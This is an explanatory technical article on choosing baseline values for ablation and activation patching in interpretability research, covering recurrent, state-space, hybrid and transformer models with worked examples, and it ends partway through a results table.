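# Ablation baselines in recurrent and long-context models

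## What an ablation measures, and how sequence models carry the past

In neural network research, ablation means replacing one of a network's internal values while the network runs, to measure how much the output depended on that value. Researchers use it to find which parts of a language model matter for a task, based on how much worse the model does after the replacement. The replacement value is called the baseline. Common baselines are zero, an average over one text or many, and a value the model computed on a different text. Choosing a baseline is more complicated in recurrent and long-context models, because the same part of the network operates at every step of a text, and what it holds depends on how much text the model has already processed.

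### Replacing one activation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results, mostly vectors, called activations. A component is the part of the network that produces a given activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) applies the term to a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an attention head or an entire layer. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new activation for each component at each token, so an ablation has to specify a position, or a range of positions, as well as a component.

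Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair it with "The Louvre is in" to explain activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the saved one. Everything after that point computes as usual, from the altered value.
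3. Compare the output with what the model gives when nobody interferes. If "Paris" has gained on "Rome", the activation carried something about which landmark the sentence names.
4. Repeat for the other components of interest.

Here the Colosseum sentence is the clean prompt and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted one. The intact run is the run without interference, and the ablated run is the run with the overwritten activation.

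The two sentences are both in English, and both state where a landmark is. They differ only in the landmark, so the patch can test only for the landmark. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test for the language of the prompt instead. Writing zeros into the activation would remove the language, the landmark and everything else together. Heimersheim and Nanda sometimes use "ablation" only for zeroing, but they also list zeros, averages and corrupted-prompt values as variants of one technique, and this wider sense is more useful. Patching position by position requires prompts that line up token for token. Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs are easy to construct for toy tasks but may be hard or impossible to find for more general behaviour.

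Researchers can also copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. This tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas an ablation tests whether it was necessary. If a later component needs correct input from both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong. If correct input from either one is enough, corrupting A alone changes nothing, but restoring A alone restores the behaviour. An ablation can therefore understate the importance of a component that has a backup. Such backups do occur in trained transformers. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component's effect was still visible but made it look much less important than it was.

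### Scoring the damage

To turn "the output got worse" into a number, Li and Janson subtract the intact model's score from the ablated model's:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\text{ablated model}) - \mathcal{P}(\text{intact model})$$

This is the ablation gap. The metric $\mathcal{P}$ is usually a loss averaged over many inputs, so a large positive gap means the component mattered. Li and Janson compute the loss against the intact model's predictions, though it is also common to compute it against the correct answers. They also warn that the gap mixes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the activation carried about the input, and spoofing is the harm from feeding later computation something false or incoherent.

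For a prompt with one right and one wrong answer, many researchers prefer the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. For the Colosseum prompt, the logit difference is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". In a made-up example, the intact run gives $15 - 10 = 5$, the corrupted run gives $9 - 13 = -4$, and a run with one patched activation gives $12 - 11 = 1$. The gap between the patched and intact runs is then $1 - 5 = -4$, which is negative because a higher logit difference is better, whereas a higher loss is worse.

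Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, rescale this so that 1 means "behaves like the intact run" and 0 means "behaves like the corrupted run". In the example:

$$\frac{1-(-4)}{5-(-4)} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

The patch has moved the model a bit less than halfway from Rome to Paris.

One advantage of the logit difference is that it cancels out the effect of a component that raises every city name's score equally. It is also additive. Two extra points on the logit of "Rome" always add two to the difference, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same two points may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can also rise when a patch only damages the model. In a run on the corrupted prompt, "Paris" has a high score, so any patch that scrambles the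 model and flattens its predictions will lower that score and raise the difference, as if it had restored knowledge of Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' scores separately.

### Recurrent networks and their gates

Remembering four words of context is easy, but remembering ten thousand is hard, and architectures differ mainly in how they make earlier tokens available to the current one. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes this as a choice about compression: attention keeps the whole context, which takes more time and memory, while a recurrent model compresses the context into a fixed-size state and is limited by how well it does so.

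The simplest recurrent network has a single update rule, which it applies at every step $t$ to the current token's vector $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every step. Everything the network retains from tokens 1 to $t-1$ must pass through $h_{t-1}$, and each step recomputes the whole vector, so old information tends to fade.

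The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$. In its now standard form, three gates control it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. With $\tilde c_t$ for the new candidate content and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

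The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of each old entry that is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. An entry whose forget gate stays at 1 keeps its old content indefinitely. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 37% of the content remains after 100 steps and effectively none after 10,000.

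### State-space layers

A state-space layer keeps the idea of a gated state and drops the $\tanh$ between one state and the next:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

The layer's output then combines the current input with the new state:

$$y_t = D x_t + C_t h_t$$

In Mamba, the best-known model of this type, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are single numbers, $h_t$ is a short vector, and each layer runs many such recurrences side by side. $A_t$ shrinks the old state, $B_t$ writes the new input into it, $C_t$ reads an output from it, and $D$ passes the current input straight to the output.

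Earlier state-space models used the same matrices at every step. Gu and Dao argue that fixed matrices cannot pick out relevant tokens that appear at irregular intervals, so Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ (unrelated to the ablation gap) from the current token. The step size controls both writing and forgetting, since each entry of $A_t$ equals $\exp(-\Delta_t a)$ for some positive constant $a$, and $B_t$ is proportional to $\Delta_t$. With $a = 1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes almost nothing, while a step size of 3 keeps 5% and writes the new token strongly.

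Because the update is linear in the state, one can unroll it. Starting from an empty state,

$$y_t = D x_t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_t \,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{i+1})\, B_i x_i$$

Every earlier token appears in this sum, scaled down by all the $A$s that came after it, but the layer stores only the running total. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state may cover the entire history without keeping any past token separately retrievable.

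The recurrent layers in several large 2026 models come from a neighbouring family, linear attention, in which the state is a matrix $S_t$ that maps "keys" to "values". *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out the rule for one of them, Kimi Delta Attention. The layer first shrinks the old matrix by a decay $G_t$. It multiplies the result by the new token's key $k_t$, to find which value the matrix already holds under that key, and then writes back a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference between that value and the new one, $v_t$:

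$$S_t = S_{t-1}G_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}G_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Multiplying out gives $S_t = S_{t-1}G_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, again the old state times a transition, plus a new write. The closely related Gated DeltaNet uses one decay number for the whole matrix, while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate one for each key dimension.

### Attention, with and without a window

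An attention layer has no running total. It computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. At position $t$ it compares the query $q_t$ with the keys of the tokens in some permitted set $\mathcal{R}_t$, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{R}_t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}_t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

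Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A layer usually contains several heads, each of which does this with its own queries.

In full attention $\mathcal{R}_t$ contains every token up to $t$, so the model has to store all earlier keys and values in a KV cache while it generates text. The cache's size in bytes for one text is $2TLHds$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers that store keys and values, $H$ the number of stored heads per layer, $d$ the length of each key or value vector, and $s$ the bytes per number. A model with 32 such layers, 8 stored heads, vectors of length 128 and 2 bytes per number needs about 131 kilobytes per token. Its cache grows from 1.3 megabytes after 10 tokens to 1.3 gigabytes after 10,000, while a recurrent state stays the same size.

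Sliding-window attention uses the same equations but limits $\mathcal{R}_t$ to the last $W$ tokens, so the cache stops growing once it holds $W$ entries. Up to position $W$ the layer is identical to full attention. Beyond it, the layer cannot directly access tokens older than the window, but they can still influence it indirectly, because lower layers computed the vectors inside the window using windows of their own.

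### Hybrids

A hybrid model combines attention layers, which can retrieve earlier tokens exactly, with recurrent or state-space layers, which use less compute. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sequential hybrids, in which one kind of layer feeds the other, from parallel hybrids, in which both receive the same input and the model merges their outputs. Jamba and Qwen3.5 alternate the two kinds of layer, while Falcon-H1 runs them in parallel (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*).

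The description of a sequential design is mostly a list of which layers keep full attention, and *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) optimises that list under a fixed budget. Some designs use no full attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) tests hybrids with five linear-attention layers for every sliding-window layer and a window of 2,048 tokens, so memory use stays constant however long the text gets.

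Tan and colleagues catalogued the designs of publicly documented models up to September 2026. These are some of the recent ones:

| Model | Release | Layers with constant memory | Layers with a growing cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention, 3 in 4 | full attention over compressed keys and values, 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 in 4 | full attention, 1 in 4 |
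| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention, 34 layers | sparse attention (a selected subset of tokens), 11 layers |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Mamba | full attention |
| Gemma 4 | July 2026 | sliding window, 4 or 5 to each full layer | full attention |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | sliding window, 60 layers | full attention, 10 layers |

Tan and colleagues count models that mix different kinds of attention as hybrids, even if they have no recurrent layers, as with Gemma 4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. By this definition, hybrids rose from none of the 6 releases in 2022–2023 to 17 of the 27 in 2026, and 9 of those 17 contain recurrent layers. Of the eleven high-scoring open-weight models in their snapshot, five have recurrent layers, and all eleven have some attention that can retrieve individual tokens.

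### Where one can intervene

A recurrent layer offers three main places to replace an activation:

- the input, meaning the vector on its way into the recurrence;
- the state, meaning $h_t$ (in an LSTM, $c_t$ and $h_t$) at one position or at several;
- the output, meaning $y_t$ or whatever the layer finally passes on.

The gates of an LSTM and the $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ of Mamba are activations too, since the network computes them from its input, and they can be overwritten in the same way. Real layers also have components that the equations leave out. A Mamba layer sends its input through a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it, then through the state-space recurrence, and then multiplies the result by a further gate. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, working on a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, intervened at the layer's input, around the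 convolution, at the input to the recurrence, at the state for individual positions, and at the output. The input to a layer is the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Overwriting it in place would also change what all later layers receive, so they made a separate copy for the layer under test.

In an attention layer the sites are:

- the keys $k_i$, which determine how well token $i$ matches later queries;
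- the values $v_i$, which determine what a match contributes;
- the weights $a_{t,i}$;
- the output $o_t$, for one head or for the whole layer.

Hybrid models allow coarser interventions because, after processing a text, they hold two records of it, the KV cache and the recurrent state. Afendulev and colleagues intervene on each record as a whole. They either discard one and keep the other, or pair the cache from one text with the state from another.

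Each of these sites exists at every position and follows the same equations there, but its contents are less comparable across positions. For example, a Mamba-2 head with a 128-by-64 state has 8,192 numbers, which summarise 10 tokens at step 10 and up to 10,000 tokens at step 10,000, when the contributions of most tokens have faded through thousands of multiplications. The output of a full-attention head is an average over 10 values at step 10 and over 10,000 at step 10,000, or 2,048 at the later step if the head has a window of that length. An ablation has to use some value to represent the component's absence at both steps, and a value that is ordinary at step 10 may be one that the model never produces at step 10,000.

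## The replacement values and what each one removes

Let $a(x,t)$ be the activation of one component at position $t$ of an input $x$, and let $b(x,t)$ be the baseline that replaces it. Suppose for simplicity that the dataset has $N$ inputs of $T$ positions each. The main options are:

| Baseline | Value of $b(x,t)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Pooled mean | $\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{x'}\sum_{s=1}^{T} a(x',s)$ |
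| Per-position mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} a(x',t)$ |
| Sequence mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} a(x,s)$ |
| Running mean | $\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} a(x,s)$ |
| Random donor | $a(x',t)$, with $x'$ drawn at random from the dataset |
| Matched donor | $a(\pi(x),t)$, where $\pi(x)$ is a copy of $x$ with one relevant detail changed |
| Optimal constant | $a^*$, the fixed value that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss |

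Resample ablation replaces an activation with a donor's, whether the donor is random or matched. "Mean ablation" is less specific. *Successor Heads* (2023), for instance, defines it as using the average head output over a chosen distribution, which covers both the pooled and the per-position mean.

The running mean at position $t$ averages only the earlier positions. Including position $t$ would keep a share $1/t$ of the value that the ablation is supposed to remove, and at position 1 it would keep the whole value. Because position 1 has no earlier positions to average, the experimenter has to supply a value there.

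### Two inputs, four steps

In this example, a component's activation is a single number and the dataset has two inputs. Input A produces the activations 1, 2, 3, 4, and input B produces 3, 4, 5, 10.

| Value at steps 1 to 4 | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pooled mean | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Per-position mean | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 7 |
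| Sequence mean | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 |
| Running mean | none, 1, 1.5, 2 | none, 3, 3.5, 4 |
| Donor (the other input) | 3, 4, 5, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The eight intact values add up to 32, so the pooled mean is 4. At step 4, the two inputs have values of 4 and 10, so the per-position mean there is 7. Input A's values add up to 10 and input B's to 22, so their sequence means are 2.5 and 5.5.

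A decomposition from *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) makes it easier to see what each average removes. It splits every activation into a global mean, a part that depends only on the position, a part that depends only on the input, and a residual. For input A at step 4:

$$4 = \underbrace{4}_{\text{global}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{position}} \underbrace{-\,1.5}_{\text{input}} \underbrace{-\,1.5}_{\text{residual}}$$

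The pooled mean keeps only the global part, and zero keeps nothing. The per-position mean keeps the global and position parts, and the sequence mean keeps the global and input parts. A component that only counts tokens would therefore have no gap under the per-position mean, since every input gives the same count at the same step, but it could have a large gap under the pooled mean.

### Averages from the same text

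The sequence mean needs no dataset and stays at the typical scale of the text, but it doesn't remove everything the activation carried about the input. In the example, a later layer could distinguish the two inputs perfectly, because the mean is always 2.5 for A and 5.5 for B.

The sequence mean also brings in information from the future. Input B's mean of 5.5 is higher than any of its first three values because the 10 at step 4 pulls it up. If B had ended with 6 instead, the replacement at step 1 would have been 4.5, even though a causal model at step 1 has not yet processed step 4. In a language model, this amounts to leaking the answers. If a component represents the current token, its sequence mean mixes information about all the tokens in the text, including those the model is about to predict. It is unclear how much the model could benefit, because training never taught the later layers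 to read upcoming tokens from that component. Still, the leak can reduce the gap for a reason unrelated to the component's importance.

The running mean avoids the leak, but it still carries information about the input.

No published study seems to have compared a sequence mean with the other baselines on the same components. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) comes closest. It studies neurons in GPT-2 Small that adjust how confident the model's predictions are. These neurons respond strongly when a text starts repeating itself. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated passage by looking up what followed last time, help to drive them. The experiment replaced an induction head's output with its average over the second half of the sequence, where the repetition happens, to keep a generic signal that repetition is under way while removing information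 about particular tokens. This lowered one neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8, whereas turning the same head off by directing its attention to the beginning-of-text token lowered it to about 4. The average therefore preserved most of the head's effect on that neuron.

The same average had little effect on the first half of the text, where it gave later layers a signal of a repetition that had not happened yet. If that signal were enough by itself, the neurons should have become more active there. The paper speculates that they also need a second signal, from components that the experiment did not change. This is a single case, and the average came from a stretch of text chosen for its content, so it provides little evidence about how a plain sequence mean would behave in general.

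*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) also provides indirect evidence that an average along a sequence can carry a lot of usable context. It studies networks that label each position of a sequence, some of which have normalisation layers that compute their statistics over the whole sequence. On simulated genomic data, removing the blocks that provide long-range context from a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.351. Training a network without those blocks from the start lowered accuracy by only 0.042, because the network got most of the missing context from the normalisation statistics. These networks had learned to use the averages, which a language model under ablation has not, but the result does show that the averages contain this context.

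### Deletion, spoofing and total ablation

Li and Janson divide ablations into two classes by what the baseline still reveals about the input. In a total ablation, the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, while in a partial ablation it may depend on the input. Zero, the pooled and per-position means, the random donor and the optimal constant are total. The sequence mean, the running mean, the matched donor and the addition of random noise to the original activation are partial. "Total" refers only to the replaced value, since the rest of the network still holds plenty of information about the input.

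Replacing activations with their per-position mean can stop being a total ablation when inputs differ in length. If only one text in the dataset reaches position 900, the mean at that position is that text's own activation. Li and Janson handled this problem by averaging each position separately only up to the length of the shortest prompt, then using one pooled mean for all later positions. In a long-context dataset, the shortest text may be very short, so this fix would lose much of the benefit of averaging by position.

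All total ablations delete everything the activation carried about the input, but they differ in how much spoofing they add. Spoofing can happen in two ways. The replacement value can make the model treat the input as if it were a different one. It can also conflict with the information from other components, so that later layers receive a combination unlike any in training and produce incoherent output.

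A hypothetical classifier with two equally common inputs, $x$ and $x'$, shows the difference between deletion and the first form of spoofing. The classifier depends entirely on one component to choose between two labels, and it is 99% confident in the right label each time. The loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If an ablation only deleted the component's information, a sensible model would answer 50–50, and the loss would be 0.64. If the ablation instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is 99% confident in the wrong label and the loss is 4.5. A random donor comes from the other input half the time, so its average loss is about 2.25, over three times the loss from deletion. In Li and Janson's version of this example, the classifier is fully confident, and the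 loss from the wrong donor is infinite.

### The optimal constant

Since spoofing can only add to the damage from a total ablation, Li and Janson propose looking for the replacement that does the least damage. Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's output and $M(x;b)$ for its output when the component is fixed at $b$. The average loss for a given constant, and the best constant, are

$$g(b) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X;b),\,M(X))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_b\, g(b)$$

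With KL divergence as the loss, the intact model scores zero against itself, so $g(b)$ is also the ablation gap. The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap than $a^*$ is short:

1. Any total ablation amounts to drawing a replacement $B$ from some distribution that does not depend on the input. For zero or a mean, $B$ always has the same value. For a random donor it varies.
2. Because $B$ is independent of $X$, the average loss in the cases where $B=b$ is exactly $g(b)$. The overall gap is therefore $\mathbb{E}[g(B)]$.
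3. Every $g(b)$ is at least $g(a^*)$, so their average is too.

Any excess over the optimal gap must be spoofing, because the optimal constant gives a lower loss without carrying any more information about the input. The optimal gap can also contain spoofing, since a component that always sends a strong, specific signal may have no value that a later layer would treat as "no information".

In practice there is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds only an approximately optimal constant. They also raise a deeper objection, that a constant chosen to restore performance may do so by activating a mechanism the intact model didn't use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. But the backup components in trained transformers suggest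 that some redundancy survives training, so the possibility seems worth taking seriously.

### What the baselines cost with a linear readout

The differences are easiest to calculate when the rest of the model is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error. Suppose the output is $y = a + c$, where $c$ does not depend on $a$, and $a$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Replacing $a$ with a constant $b$ changes the output by $a-b = (a-\mu)+(\mu-b)$. When we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes, leaving

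$$\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu-b)^2$$

So zero costs $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, the variance plus the squared mean. The mean costs $\sigma^2$, and no other constant does better. For an independent donor $a'$ with the same distribution, the variances of $a$ and $a'$ add up:

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-a')^2] = 2\sigma^2$$

For an activation with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the expected squared change is 104 when the replacement is zero, 4 when it is the mean, and 8 when it is the value from a random donor. Deleting the activation's variation across inputs accounts for 4 in each case. Zero ablation adds 100 by removing a constant offset that carries no information about the input, and resampling adds 4 through the donor's own deviations from the mean.

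A matched donor's activation is correlated with the original. If the two have the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation is $\rho$, the expected squared difference between them is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this is 0.8, much less than the 4 for replacement with the mean, because the donor's activation keeps most of the information about the input.

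The squared-mean term probably explains a pattern in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which ablated units involved in grammar by replacing their activations with either zeros or means. The accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five families of models, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations were very close to zero in those five families, but often clearly different from zero in GPT-2.

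For the two inputs in the earlier example, the average error over all eight values is 22.5 for zero, 6.5 for the pooled mean, 4.25 for the sequence mean and 3 for the per-position mean. The sequence mean has a lower error than the pooled mean because it keeps information about which input it is. The per-position mean has the lowest error even though it adjusts only for the step and keeps no information about the input.

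It also matters whether the optimal constant is the same at every position. When Li and Janson ablate single components, they train a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. When they look for circuits (small sets of components that can perform a task while everything else is ablated), they train one constant per component and use it at all positions. They initialize it to an average that leaves out the early positions, because those may be unusual. Neither version replaces the activation of the padding token at the start, which is the same for every input.

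The proof shows only that each version is optimal among alternatives of the same form. A shared "optimal" constant can still do worse than an ordinary mean that varies by position. In the example, the best shared constant is 4, with a loss of 6.5, and the per-position mean has less than half that loss. In Li and Janson's circuit experiments on GPT-2, the shared constant did much better than position-specific versions of the other baselines, but their prompts were only a sentence or two long, so activations had little time to drift. They see the shared constant as an advantage because it also works on ordinary text that does not line up position by position.

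### When the readout is nonlinear

In a real network, the mean has no special status as a replacement value. Suppose an activation is $+1$ for half the inputs and $-1$ for the other half, and the next layer squares it. The result is always 1, so the later computation uses no information from the activation, and resampling correctly gives a gap of zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 0, whose square is 0, so it produces an error of 1 on every input, and all of that error is spoofing.

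The classifier from earlier shows the opposite. If its component is also $+1$ or $-1$, and a smooth function turns $+1$ into 99% for one label and $-1$ into 99% for the other, the mean of 0 gives exactly the 50–50 answer that deletion should give. Here the spoofing comes from the random donor, whose value produces 99% confidence in a label regardless of the input. Which baseline is better depends on the function applied to the activation, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

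*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) replaced activations with a mean that has no natural meaning. The mean was taken over 200 trials, 50 from each of four outcomes, such as correctly spotting an error or raising a false alarm. Balancing the outcomes keeps the mean from favouring one verdict, but it doesn't make the mean encode medium confidence, just as the average of the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" isn't a vector for "mediocre".

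Recurrent networks multiply gates over many steps, which can make the problem much worse. For example, an LSTM's forget gate might stay at 1 on half the inputs and at 0.9 on the other half. After 100 steps, the network keeps all of the old content on the first half and almost none on the second, an average of about 50%. If we hold the gate at its mean of 0.95, the network keeps only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, on every input.

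### Choosing a baseline for a question

In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation of a model's behaviour. It replaces whatever the explanation treats as unimportant with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is right, this should not worsen the model's performance. The researchers gave three arguments against using zero or the mean instead of resampling.

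Zero and mean ablation can both give a component a value it never produces, as in the squaring example. They can also distort the score in either direction. Suppose a component is irrelevant on some subset of the data, but fixing it at its mean happens to raise the model's numerical predictions. The ablation makes the component look useful if those predictions were already too high, and improves the model if they were too low. Finally, a constant removes variation, and that variation may be what harms performance. Suppose a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, normally relies on modules 1 and 2 but has learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Zeroing module 2 makes the model switch to module 3, so the loss hardly changes and module 2 looks irrelevant. With a donor's value, the model keeps using module 2 but gets the wrong content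 from it, and does much worse.

Li and Janson dispute that donors keep a model within its normal range. The value of one neuron can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. A donor's value may be ordinary by itself, but the model never produces it in combination with the other activations. Even if the combination were realistic, the model could still give the answer to the donor's input instead of its own.

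Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, favour both means and donors over zero, but an accompanying post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, describes a donor pushing a model towards one wrong answer. The task was to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With mean ablation, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance level. With resampling, it fell to 0%, because a donor athlete from another sport made the model answer with that sport. The 33% result is more informative about whether the component carries the athlete's sport, since mean ablation removed the answer without introducing a false one. The post suggests that means over very few prompts have a milder form of the same problem. This is consistent with the linear case, where replacing a value with the average of $n$ independent donors gives an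 expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. For a variance of 4, the error is 8 with one donor, 5 with four, and 4.04 with a hundred.

Averaging the losses over many donors makes a resampling estimate less noisy, but the expected increase in loss stays at $2\sigma^2$. Reducing it to $\sigma^2$ requires averaging the model's outputs over the donors and then scoring the average. This is equivalent to using the mean if the readout is linear. With a nonlinear readout, it is a different experiment and takes more compute because the model must run once per donor, but it arguably comes closest to measuring what the model would predict without access to the component's value.

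The usual argument for the mean is similar. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, argue that the mean is the most general estimate of a value that a later component does not receive, while a zero can be highly unusual and act as a strong signal of its own. Miller and colleagues add that means and donors remove only what varies across the chosen dataset. If every sentence in the dataset ends just before a person's name, the ablation removes the information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name comes next. The dataset is therefore part of the baseline. The same component can have quite a different mean over general web text, and substituting that mean would also remove the expectation of a name.

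Zero makes sense if that constant part is also in question. In the discussion under *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a commenter argued that zero is right for someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, and the reply on behalf of the paper agreed. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post, describes the extreme case, in which a group of components outputs the same non-zero value throughout the dataset. Resampling that output changes nothing, but zeroing it can ruin the model. Both results are correct, because the behaviour needs the group's output even though it doesn't distinguish between inputs.

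Mixing up the two questions has led to at least one misleading comparison. Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested circuit-finding algorithms on tiny transformers whose weights had been compiled from known programs. They defined the correct circuits using zero ablation, but the algorithms searched with resampling. Resampling preserves any information shared by all inputs, so a search that uses it can leave out the components that supply that information. The algorithms scored fairly poorly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits using resampling, and made two of the algorithms ablate the connections between components instead of whole components, all three found the circuits perfectly.

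Zeroing can disrupt a layer that relies on an offset of 10 in its input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the components outside it were zeroed than when they were set to their means. Some of the extra components may supply constants that the task requires. Others may be included only because zeroing an irrelevant component would disrupt a relevant one downstream, and the zero-ablation score alone can't separate the two cases. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, partly correct for this by zeroing a circuit, then zeroing a random set with the same number of each type of component, and counting only the difference in accuracy. This subtracts the general harm of zeroing that many components, but not any harm specific to the ones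 in the circuit.

Constants have another weakness when an experiment ablates many components at once. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, another LessWrong post, warns that a search over a large network can find sets of important components whose errors under zero or mean ablation cancel out. The remaining circuit then gets the right answer without doing the computation that the intact model does. Trained constants give the search even more freedom. Li and Janson decided against a separate constant for every connection between components, partly because this could arguably increase the model's computational capacity.

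A matched donor is the most precise option when the researcher already knows which distinction to test. As with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, the patch finds only components that respond to the difference between the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the second "John" to "Alice" tests for components that depend on a repeated name, whereas changing all the names tests for all the components involved. Some prompts allow a donor that favours no particular wrong answer. For sentences like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", where the model should continue with a later year, the usual donor changes the first year to 1801, which makes nearly every continuation valid.

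Li and Janson think that matched donors, where they exist, may have been the best earlier way of measuring deletion, because they share most tokens with the original and so avoid most contradictions. They also point out that one added word can misalign the donor with the original. If the original is "Paris is a city in the country of" and the donor is "Paris is not a city in the country of", a position-by-position patch gives every position from the third word on an activation computed at a different word. It replaces the activation at "city" with one from "a", and the activation at "in" with one from "city".

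## How far the baselines disagree in transformers

Nearly all published comparisons of baselines use transformers. Two baselines can disagree about the size of a component's effect, its sign (whether the component helps or hurts), or which components rank highest. Which disagreement matters depends on the conclusion. A baseline that tripled every effect would undermine the claim that a head accounts for half of a model's performance, but it would leave a list of the ten most important heads unchanged. However, many circuit-finding methods keep every component whose effect exceeds a fixed threshold, so an error in size also changes which components they select. A wrong sign is usually the most serious error, because it makes a head that supports the right answer appear to suppress it.

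### Six baselines on one task

Much of the evidence comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt says that Mary and John visited a shop, then continues "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, completes it with "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads use this to steer the attention of name mover heads away from "Mary", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. A few negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer.

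Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block (the part of a layer that processes every token separately) with six baselines. Their matched donor was the same sentence with other names chosen at random.

| Baseline | Optimal constant's gap as a share of this baseline's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched donor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random donor | 17.7% | 0.828 |
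| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over matched donors | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched donor | 88.9% | 1 |
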